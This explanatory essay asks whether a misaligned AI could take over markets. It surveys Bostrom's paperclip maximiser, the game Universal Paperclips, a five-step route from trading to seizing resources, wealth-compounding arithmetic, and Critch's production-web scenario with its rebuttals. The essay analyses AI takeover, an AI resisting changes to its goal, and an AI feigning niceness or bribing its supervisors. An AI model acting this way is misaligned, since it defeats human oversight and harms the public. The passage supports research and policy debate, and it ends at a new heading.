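# Could a misaligned AI take over markets and erode human economic and political control?

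## What it would mean for an AI to take over markets

An AI takeover of markets is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, instead of people, decide most of what an economy makes, who gets it and where the profits go. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers discuss it as one way people might lose control of their future without a war or a coup. Bales (2024) observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems already trade stocks, drive cars and act as personal assistants. They mostly do so on people's behalf and within limits people set. The worry is what happens if these systems become far more numerous and capable, the limits loosen, and the systems' goals turn out to differ slightly from the ones people intended.

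### Goals that miss

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those of the people it is meant to serve. As Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Nobody would worry about such a system. How much a misalignment matters depends on how far the goals diverge and on how much the system can do to pursue its own.

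Such goals usually come from measurement. For example, the owners of a video website may want viewers to enjoy their evenings and be glad they watched. Nobody can measure that directly, so the owners count minutes watched and set a recommendation program to increase the number. Minutes watched is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people want but doesn't always match it. The program is an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its goal. At first this works well, because good videos hold people longer than bad ones. Then the program finds that recommending a series of videos about celebrity feuds keeps people watching until three in the morning, which increases minutes watched even if viewers regret it.

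Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the proxy gap as true value minus proxy score. Suppose, using made-up marks out of ten, that a gardening lesson is worth 8 to the viewer and scores 5 on watch-time, while the feuds are worth 2 and score 9. The gaps are 3 and −7. An optimiser given only the scores picks the feuds every time. Sales, profit and market share are proxies of the same sort, so the problem carries over easily from video recommendations to companies.

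A weak optimiser with a bad proxy does little damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this for an AI that understands its surroundings well and picks whichever plan maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about, but a sufficiently capable AI tends towards catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Their example is a coding agent at an electricity company. If it does nothing, the grid runs as it did under human management, and if it acts at random, it will hardly get a change accepted. The danger comes from an extremely capable agent that maximises a score built from outage counts and periodic tests. They also prove that limiting the AI's capability by the right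 amount averts the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

Real AI systems may not resemble the one in the theorem. Thorstad doubts that advanced AI would take its instructions so literally. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what an agent with a budget would do, but it does count against the idea that AI would fail to understand the purpose of its instructions.

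### Why money helps with almost any goal

Even an AI with odd goals could have a reason to enter markets, because money is useful for nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2012) instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because those help whatever the final goal is. An AI built to cure a disease could use more computers and electricity, and the money to pay for them. So could Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

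Thorstad objects that people move from "money would help" to "the AI will go after money", and then to "it will go after so much that humanity loses control for good", when each step needs its own argument. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI with several goals, some of them decent, might be restrained in the same way. Showing that it would not be requires an argument about its particular goals as well as the general usefulness of money.

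The scope of a goal also matters. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One has to advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade, so it needs few resources and soon has them. The other has to make as much money as it can, with no limit on when or how, so more resources are always useful to it. Bales treats it as an open empirical question which kind of goal advanced systems will tend to have, but a business is a natural place to find the second kind.

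### Three outcomes that people run together

"Taking over the market" can mean at least three things, and people often use an argument for one as an argument for another.

In the most modest sense, taking over markets means that an AI dominates one market. For example, an AI might run a parcel company at such low cost that its competitors close. It may then have market power, which is the ability to set prices instead of accepting them. The only pharmacy on an island has a lot of market power, while a wheat farmer has none and must accept the going rate. A large share of sales does not guarantee market power, because the parcel company has to keep its prices low if rivals can come back as soon as prices rise.

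A much bigger change would be AIs controlling most wealth or production, including factories, land, ships and computers. An even bigger one would be people losing the ability to change course through law or force. The laws they passed might have no effect, or they might be able to switch the systems off only by cutting their own supply of food and power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, uses a similar threshold for "loss of control": AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The report distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control themselves, from passive loss, where people gradually lose control by relying heavily on AI for decisions and important services.

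The public can still use law and force against a company that dominates one market. Standard Oil dominated American oil refining for decades, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up. The imaginary parcel company could charge what it liked and still lose in court. The public would lose the ability to change course only if something more happened, perhaps if the profits bought enough political influence to block the case, or if so much else depended on the parcels that no government dared to interfere, and the same thing happened in one industry after another. These further steps may be plausible, but the argument has to support them.

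*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. Control comes in levels, and losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a town could lose all control over its parcel deliveries but still control its taxes and policing.

Controlling most of the wealth would bring AI systems closer to full control, but wouldn't guarantee it. Property is worth having because courts and police protect it, and as long as people run those institutions, they can tax it or take it away. This check would be much weaker if AI systems ran those institutions too. The worst outcome could also happen without the other two. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If automated systems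 made an economy too complex for anyone to understand, people might own every share in it and still be unable to control it.

### How people steer an economy now

People have four levers on an economy, and AI could weaken each of them.

- They work, and can strike, quit or refuse an order. If a machine does the job for less, an employer can ignore the refusal.
- They spend, and firms compete to please them. If wages dry up, or machines become the larger customers, firms have less reason to make what people like.
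- They own things, and owners can hire and dismiss managers. If an AI makes thousands of decisions a day that no owner can follow, the right to dismiss it may remain while the knowledge of when to use it goes.
- They vote, and the law backs the result with courts, police and in the end the army. If governments come to depend on AI-run firms for revenue or for running their own services, they may find they cannot afford to enforce the law against them.

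The levers depend on one another. Wages from work fund people's spending and the taxes that support the state, and saving from wages is how most people come to own anything. Losing work would therefore strain the other levers, even if nobody interfered with them directly.

In economics, demand means willingness to buy backed by something to give in exchange. A hungry person with no money needs food but doesn't add to demand for it. An AI-run firm that orders ten thousand computer chips does add to demand, whether or not it feels anything about the chips. Because the definition doesn't require the buyer to be human, economists can debate whether an economy could do without human customers.

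Owning an asset is different from controlling it. Someone with a pension may own small stakes in five hundred companies without knowing what any of them are doing, while managers make the decisions. Control in practice depends on permissions, meaning what a system or a person has authority to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts starting financial transactions and opening accounts online among the permissions that raise the stakes when people deploy an AI. An AI with permissions like those can direct a great deal of money without legally owning any of it. Conversely, an owner who delegates all the daily work still has control if they can understand what is going on, step in, and enforce a refusal. Data on who owns what would not show who has control in either case.

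### Whether powerful AI means powerless people

Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire great power and asks whether people would then become correspondingly weak. This doesn't follow, at least not directly, because "power" has two meanings.

Power-to is the capacity to do things, while power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-over becomes disempowering when it is illegitimate. A good basketball coach, by contrast, has power over the team and leaves it better off. Someone always loses when power-over is illegitimate, but people can gain power-to without anyone losing. If a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. Money is useful for almost any goal because it gives power-to. So an argument that starts with an AI's reasons to gather money and ends with people losing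 power has switched from power-to to power-over.

Bales thinks the argument can be repaired. An AI might use its wealth to gain power over people, either to direct their labour or to stop them interfering. Gathering resources might also be harmful in itself. A new mining technique can leave everybody with more metal, but when the stock is limited, whatever one party takes is unavailable to others, and an AI with a boundless goal has no natural stopping point.

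Disempowerment comes in three forms. Domination means that AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing something they find worthwhile. Disenfranchisement means that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, whether through democracy, a dictator or any other process in which humans play a central part. One form can occur without the others. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and lives well on them while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity is disenfranchised in that future because it has no say in most of what happens, even though nobody is poor or under orders.

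In markets, people would be disenfranchised if they could no longer change course, and incapacitated if they also lost their incomes and got nothing in return. Disenfranchisement here applies to humanity as a whole, so a human dictator who owned all the machines would leave nearly everybody powerless without disenfranchising the species.

### Four views

Writers on the subject fall roughly into four camps. The first thinks a single AI could buy its way to control, and relies on the claim in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that AI far more capable than humans would very likely pursue the wrong goals. The second expects competition among automated firms to push people out without any AI directing the process. This is part of what researchers call gradual disempowerment, an idea that reached a wide audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've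 never heard of*. The third expects a few human owners to end up in command of everyone else, and the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates some of the slow scenarios as ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The fourth expects trade and law to survive, for reasons like those Bales gives: nations often do better by trading than by fighting, and an AI that used force would risk retaliation from people and any AI systems they still controlled.

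The four camps disagree partly about economics. If an economy needs human customers, firms that impoverish everybody ruin themselves, and it is much harder to see how competition could push people out. If prices and competition make it expensive for a misaligned AI to spend resources on its own ends, a single AI would struggle to buy very much. How AI agents behave when they run real businesses bears on both questions. Another question is whether the law allows an AI to own a company or run one without a human owner. All four camps must also address whether governments that saw any of this happening and disliked it could still act.

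## The view that one AI could buy its way to control

Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known story of a single AI taking everything, and the original version doesn't involve markets. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine need not have human goals. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because well-meaning programmers made a mistake. It would then turn the Earth, and later growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

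Bostrom gives two reasons why people might be unable to stop such an AI. One is that the first superintelligence might have no rival, because it could plan better than people and invent technologies they lacked, and because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might happen within days. The other is that it would protect its goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that changing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to resist the change.

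In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom has the machine manage production in a factory. Asking it for only a small number of items would not necessarily make it safe. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, explains that a machine told to make ten paperclips can never be completely sure it has made ten. Checking again is always worth slightly more to it than stopping, so it could keep building instruments and computers to count the paperclips.

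The same post quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that being smart is different from wanting to dominate, and that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of aggressive men onto it. But Bostrom's machine takes over because it needs materials, not because it wants to dominate anyone. A better objection is that many goals don't reward expansion, because they are limited in scope, like that of Bales's one-minute trading adviser, or because they penalise risk. One reader in the discussion adds that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never finished optimising. That is a real restraint while somebody else pays the bill, but it also gives the machine a reason to get its own money.

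Bostrom's machine also differs from a business because its goal is to make paperclips, whether or not anybody buys them. A firm that maximised profit would cut production once buyers had enough. The thought experiment is a good argument that an odd goal combined with enormous ability would be disastrous, but it assumes the ability and doesn't explain how the AI would pay for its first factory.

### Universal Paperclips

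The game designer Frank Lantz filled that gap in 2017 with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. The player starts with a button that makes one paperclip from an inch of wire. Wire costs money, so the AI has to sell its paperclips to people. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) describes public demand as a throttle at this stage, since the AI can't grow faster than people buy. A new slogan and a catchy jingle increase demand, but not enough to remove this limit.

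The AI then starts trading shares. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* notes that this raises money far faster than selling paperclips. According to players' list of upgrades on Gamepedia, the AI can buy a controlling stake in its biggest rival, Global Fasteners, for $1 million. A full monopoly takes another $10 million and some points from strategy tournaments.

The AI also needs trust, because its human supervisors give it more computing power only as they come to trust it. It earns trust by curing cancer, solving global warming and curing baldness. Curing baldness earns twice as much trust as curing cancer. If the AI still needs more trust, it can give the supervisors cash, starting with $500,000. At 100 points of trust, it can release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". After that, all the Earth's resources are available for making paperclips,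 there are no more customers, and nothing has a price in dollars.

Unlike the thought experiment, the game illustrates how an AI could depend on customers for a long time, behave well while it did, and still drop them later. It also makes things very easy for the AI. The player pays no tax, no competition authority reviews the purchase of Global Fasteners, no rival AI trades the same shares, and the supervisors keep the money. Most importantly, wealth pays for everything until the AI has a monopoly, but Lantz had to add hypnosis to make it a ruler.

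### From selling to taking

Without the drones, the economic route to control has five steps.

1. The AI earns money by selling things, trading or working for people. It needs access to accounts, and it has to be good at business, which researchers can test by giving AI agents simulated companies to run.
2. It reinvests its profits in computers, software and equipment. Somebody has to let it keep them.
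3. It outgrows its rivals. Its returns have to stay above theirs for years, which is more likely if AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a business that one large supplier can run more cheaply than several small ones.
4. It buys influence, through lobbying, donations and newspapers, or by becoming a supplier that governments can't afford to lose.
5. It stops trading once force or persuasion costs less than paying.

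The fifth step depends on the AI's investment returns as well as on weapons. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the AI pays people $10 billion a year for electricity, and that seizing the power stations would cost it $100 billion once, including the damage and the risk of failure. If it can earn 30% a year, investing that $100 billion would bring in $30 billion a year, so it does better to invest and keep paying for electricity. If its returns fall to 5%, the investment would bring in only $5 billion a year, and seizing the power stations would be cheaper. An AI could therefore be a reliable customer while its wealth was growing fast and become dangerous when that growth slowed, or earlier if new technology made force cheap.

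According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, Bostrom's 2014 book lists making money as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that was merely the best investor in the world would fall well short. In Bostrom's main scenario, which involves little commerce, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly.

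Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful recent case for takeover by a single AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with drives that nobody chose. They expect a superhuman AI with such drives to use the Earth's matter and energy in ways that leave no room for people, and to win the resulting conflict. As one example of the many ways things could go, they tell a story about an AI called Sable that gets money and human helpers online. They compare the situation to playing a strong chess program, where anybody can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

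Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't think the market stage is necessary. An AI could steal money or talk people into helping, and once it had its own factories and power supply it would have no use for money, so closing the stock exchange to AI would not reassure them. Their argument assumes that the AI is far more capable than everybody else and that this ability would turn into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts the second assumption. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among people to a person among mice, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not run the world.

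### How fast a fortune could take over

The economic route needs a smaller gap in ability than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but it takes more time. Suppose an AI starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth, reinvests everything and earns 30% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 5%. The AI begins with 1 unit for every 999 that others hold. Each year the ratio of its wealth to theirs grows by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.24. It owns half of everything when the ratio has grown 999-fold, and the number of years this takes is

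ln(999) ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 32.

If the AI doubles its money every year, the answer is about 11 years. The result is sensitive to both rates of return:

| AI's yearly return | Everyone else's | Years until the AI owns half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 11 |
| 30% | 5% | 32 |
| 18% (30% after a 40% tax on profits) | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 5% | 148 |
| 30% | 25% | 176 |

Assuming that the AI starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth is already generous. If the world's wealth is a round $500 trillion, that share is $500 billion. An AI starting with $1 million would need about 94 years at annual returns of 30%, or 31 years at 100%.

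The most doubtful assumption is that returns stay high as the fortune grows. A clever trader with a small fortune can make 30% a year by finding other people's mistakes. When the trader owns a third of the world's wealth, there aren't enough mistakes left, and every large order moves the price against it. If the AI earned 30% only until it held 1% of the world's wealth and 10% after that, it would need about 110 years to reach half.

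When the AI in the example owns half of everything and still earns 30% a year while everyone else earns 5%, the world's total wealth must be growing by 17.5% a year. Good trading can't produce that, so the last years of the example assume an enormous economic boom. In such a boom, people who owned land, power stations or shares would probably earn much more than 5% too. If they earned 25%, the AI would need 176 years, so a fast takeover by purchase requires a boom whose gains go almost entirely to the AI.

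Taxes would slow the growth of the AI's share of wealth, and high enough taxes would stop it. If the AI earned 30% a year, a yearly tax of about 19% on its whole fortune would hold its share steady. If it doubled its money every year, the tax would have to be nearly 48%. These taxes would be far heavier than any that investors now pay, and the AI would have a strong incentive to lobby against them or hide its property by putting it in people's names.

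Confiscation is simpler, but governments have to act while they still can. At 30% a year, the AI would hold under 1% of the world's wealth after ten years, about 7% after twenty and 38% after thirty, so courts and parliaments would have a couple of decades to notice and respond. At 100% a year, it would hold about 2% after five years and half less than six years after that, about as long as a big competition case can take. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* predicts that the world would permanently close its stock markets and go back to signing papers in person before it let one trader become that dominant. Another worries more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to act in the physical world. That AI would also be harder to stop, since a government can close an exchange in an afternoon but closing the ports would leave people without food.

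### An economy where the strong take what they want

Standard economic models assume that people exchange things voluntarily, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an AI stops trading. In 2007 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a model without that assumption, which they called the jungle. It has a fixed stock of goods and ranks everyone by strength. A stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without a fight and without losing any resources. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that they are strong enough to take.

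Imagine three people and ten loaves of bread. The strongest is full after five loaves and the next strongest after four, which leaves one for the weakest. Economists would call this efficient, because nobody could have more bread without somebody else having less, but it is unpleasant for the weakest person. Piccione and Rubinstein built the model partly to tease colleagues who praise markets for their efficiency. The weakest person eats only because the other two get full, and if the strongest had an endless appetite, the others would get nothing.

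The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* suggests that the model might apply to wars, some despotic states, and university departments where senior professors can claim their juniors' parking places. *The Market and the Jungle* (2026) adds production to the model, so the hierarchy also determines what people produce. It proves that an equilibrium exists for any ranking of strength and any division of people into occupations. This version fits AI takeover better because an AI might want people's labour as well as their property. But it still assumes that coercion takes no effort or resources, and how much it takes determines when an AI would stop trading.

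*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) adds a paperclip AI to the jungle model, in which people are ranked by strength and the stronger can take from the weaker. If the AI is stronger than everyone and could use every bit of material, the only equilibrium is one in which it takes everything. An AI that could use only a limited amount would leave the rest.

Gans then assumes that the AI has to spend resources to become stronger, by methods that can be anything from clever trading to violence. It keeps going as long as the next person owns more than it would cost to overpower them. For example, suppose that people hold 100 units in equal shares, and that overpowering the weakest fraction y of them costs 40y² units. Overpowering everybody costs 40 and leaves the AI with 60, which is more than it could get by stopping earlier. If the cost is 100y² instead, the AI does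 best by stopping halfway, where it takes 50, spends 25 and keeps 25. Overpowering everybody would cost all 100 units it took. The AI tries to get as much as it can in both cases, but half the people keep their property in the second because power is more expensive.

Each step must also use only resources the AI has already taken, so the first step must require few or none. Gans observes that philosophers usually assume the AI manages this step by persuading people or trading services with them. An AI that starts with no power could likewise use trade to gain some.

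### Whether an AI would dare to build something stronger

Gans describes how an AI could take everything, then argues that it would choose not to. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI with a specialised goal, so to gain power it would have to switch on one that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everybody else's, and paperclip production would fall to zero. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off. It could still switch on a research AI to find better ways of making paperclips, because a research AI wouldn't accumulate power.

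Gans argues that an AI faces the same control problem with its successors that people face with it. The argument is clever because it uses the pessimists' own premise that controlling a stronger agent with different goals is nearly impossible. If so, AIs should find it nearly impossible too.

The weakest part of Gans's argument is the premise that self-improvement must create a new agent, and he acknowledges that his paper can't settle it. If an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, nothing in the argument stops it from taking everything. An AI with money could rent more computers, buy a port or hire a security company without creating a successor. It could also copy itself. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that an extra copy of an AI costs almost nothing once the hardware exists, and two copies that both want more paperclips in the world have no reason to fight. Gans's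 premise is more plausible if new abilities require heavy retraining, because that might change the AI's goals.

An AI might also solve its own control problem, for instance by building a specialist whose only goal was to gather resources and hand them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished. Because being switched off is irreversible, it would stay on and keep gathering power just in case, using resources its maker would have used for paperclips. This is the same problem as in the ten paperclips example, and it may well defeat a crude design. But a superintelligent AI might be much better than people at designing other AIs and checking their goals. Gans says only that such an advantage isn't obvious.

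In a shorter article for a general audience, Gans accepts that the catastrophe could happen if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves, or can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". A paperclip maximiser wouldn't need perfect confidence. Suppose it could make a million paperclips on its own, a billion with a loyal specialist and none with a disloyal one. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in a thousand. The gamble is even better if it expects people to switch it off anyway, or expects a rival AI to seize power first. Gans's conclusion is much more likely to hold for an AI that dislikes risk.

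Even if Gans is right, an AI's economic route to control stays mostly open. He concludes that a self-regulating AI would get its resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make people worse off. But the compounding example consists entirely of voluntary trade. If an AI outbids households for electricity, they pay more or go without, although they never dealt with the AI and nobody forced the power company to sell. His argument would rule out an AI that started with an ordinary goal seizing resources, but not the same AI buying half the world. Gans himself thinks the greater risk is that a person deliberately builds an AI whose goal is power.

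### Takeover as a condition for explosive growth

The compounding example works quickly only if there is an enormous boom, and Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that such a boom would require an AI takeover. In their model, output depends on software, which supplies instructions, and hardware, which carries them out. Each is of little use without the other. The instructions can come from human brains or from computers. As long as people have to supply some essential instructions, human thinking is a bottleneck, because companies can build data centres much faster than the population can grow.

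The tasks that need instructions include management, politics and military command. Growth would explode only if AI did these too, which Growiec and Prettner call a takeover. Without a takeover, they estimate that the economy would grow 1.75% a year, doubling about every 40 years. With a takeover, they expect growth to approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20–30% a year. At 25%, the economy would double about every three years.

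The takeover Growiec and Prettner describe is broader than one AI buying its way to control. It includes people voluntarily handing over decisions because their competitors have done so. Growiec and Prettner still expect a single AI to end up in charge, since software is easy to copy and a small lead in intelligence could widen as each system improved itself. They also treat the change as irreversible. The model assumes these things, so its equations can't be evidence for them.

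The link between growth and takeover also depends on how often people have to make decisions. Having a person approve every delivery would slow an automated economy drastically, but having a parliament set the rules once a year might slow growth very little. People would still have a say over the economy's direction.

Economists often imagine a benevolent planner who divides output between consumption now and investment for later. Growiec and Prettner give the same problem to a misaligned AI in charge of the economy, with paperclips in place of human consumption. The AI gives people nothing, because feeding them doesn't advance its goal. In another version, the AI pursues a proxy for human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. It cuts the water supply to the minimum, because providing water uses resources without raising its score.

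They calculate the probability of doom, by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives within a given period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change. If every probability were one half, the chance of doom would be 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The formula doesn't provide the probabilities, but it shows that preventing takeover removes both routes to disaster, while giving the AI good goals at the start removes only one.

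Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the boom. With growth of 30% a year and future welfare discounted at 1% a year, the planner would accept a 69% risk if people's satisfaction keeps rising without limit as they get richer. If satisfaction levels off, as the more cautious version of the model assumes, the acceptable risk is about seven in a million. The result depends so heavily on this one assumption that hardly any policy could rest on it. Growiec and Prettner add that the leaders of a few AI companies might make this choice for everybody, and that their past business success suggests they are less cautious than most people.

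## The view that competition among automated firms would push people out

Growiec and Prettner count it as a takeover when people hand decisions to AI because their competitors have already done so. Some writers think people could lose control of the economy this way even if no AI tried to take it. Each firm would automate for ordinary commercial reasons, and the firms would gradually come to serve each other instead of people.

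### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described such an economy in his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?* He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the profit for some other reason.

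Then the company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories, and measured growth could be high, but no people would benefit.

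Alexander himself raises a good objection, which is that every company should serve a human customer, either directly or through other companies. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, and so on. The chain of shareholders should also end with a person. A loop without people would therefore have to form by accident. In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the two could expand forever without any other customer. He says he doesn't know enough to tell whether a whole economy could end up in such a loop, a question that models of a machine-only economy are meant to answer.

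Long supply chains might also let production drift away from what customers want. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and 99% of each company's work serves the company it supplies. Then only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the mine's work serves the customer. This assumes the errors never cancel out and nobody corrects them. In practice, customers correct many errors by refusing to buy, so the drift would be most dangerous in an economy where human customers had already stopped mattering.

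Alexander didn't expect this future. He thought that superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the idea more specific. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. The main version, which he labels 1a, goes like this:

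1. Software companies sell management assistants that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that keep human managers fall behind.
2. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with robot manufacturers to form a production web, a network of automated firms that trade with each other and need nothing from people.
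3. One of these firms develops a software engineer that can improve the management assistants. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Competition law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting wonderful products for very little money.
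5. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down.
6. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

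The early steps extend things that businesses already do. The later ones need more explanation, because the firms' owners also need breathable air to survive. Critch says the firms' goal is roughly to maximise production within their industries, but that their real goals are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters, which early training tuned for productive business practices.

### Why it might not matter who moves first

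Critch's version 1c gives banks and governments a better chance. Some banks automate and keep the firms as customers, so the firms' transactions still leave a paper trail. Governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how it benefits society. But a few countries set looser rules, attract the firms and boom, and the stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that doing so would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. The story ends the same way as 1a.

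In version 1a of the story, regulators fail because they can't see what is happening. In 1c they can see it, but acting would do too much harm. Better record-keeping would therefore solve the problem in 1a but not in 1c. In 1b, the software replaces engineers before managers, but the outcome is the same.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means the process continues if something disturbs one participant. "Agent-agnostic" means the outcome hardly depends on which participant performs which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, she soon catches up. Several people may take turns at the front, but the group still gets to the restaurant. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to skip dinner.

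In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A firm that slows down to be careful loses business to faster firms, and the same goes for countries. Closing a dangerous company or repairing its AI would achieve little if another company took its place. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

The same author wrote all three stories and assumed in each that the fastest firms win, so their shared ending doesn't show that it would be hard to avoid. One reviewer, who considered the post among the most important ever written on AI risk, still found this assumption unconvincing. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a firm that automates too much. These obstacles might only delay the process, but a delay of twenty years rather than two would give governments far more time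 to respond.

### Could an automated firm still serve its owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments under Critch's post that competition alone can't explain why people would be pushed out. A firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could be as automated and efficient as any other firm in the network and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why their owners never get anything back. If oxygen ran short, an AI loyal to its owners would work as hard to secure it as other AIs worked to build factories. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned.

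Looking after people does leave a firm with less to reinvest. Christiano thought that this disadvantage would be tiny, and some arithmetic shows when he is right. Suppose that one investor reinvests 99% of their returns and another reinvests 95%, and that their wealth grows at rates proportional to those percentages. When the first investor's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the second's has grown by a factor of

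10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900.

The second investor has lost about 31% relative to the first during this enormous boom. (Christiano's own rough estimate was about half.) But someone who had to spend half of their returns would have grown only about 105 times richer and lost 99% relative to the first investor. So very rich owners could easily afford to keep people alive and comfortable, while people who spend a large part of their income would lose nearly all their economic influence even as they got richer.

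Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition would reduce it. At first, the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without them, even though it may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement harder. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between firms, which better alignment techniques alone wouldn't solve.

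Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a perfect example of a misaligned AI. The disagreement is partly about what "misaligned" means, but it is also about how much speed a firm loses by keeping its AI loyal. If a few people can check the AI's loyalty in an afternoon, a board has little reason to skip the check, but if it takes months, the firms whose boards skip it will outcompete the others.

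The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments would probably intervene. If officials had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that the race was going to kill them too, and a handful of major powers could force everyone to slow down. He compared this to the way those powers have avoided nuclear war. His argument works only if governments have trustworthy AI before the firms become too strong, so it also depends on solving alignment.

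Even if Christiano is right, he has shown only that shareholders could be safe. Tom Davidson has also argued that owners would keep control, but most people own very little. Shareholders might not be entirely safe either. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, so an AI that faithfully maximised the share price could still seriously harm them.

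### Gradual disempowerment

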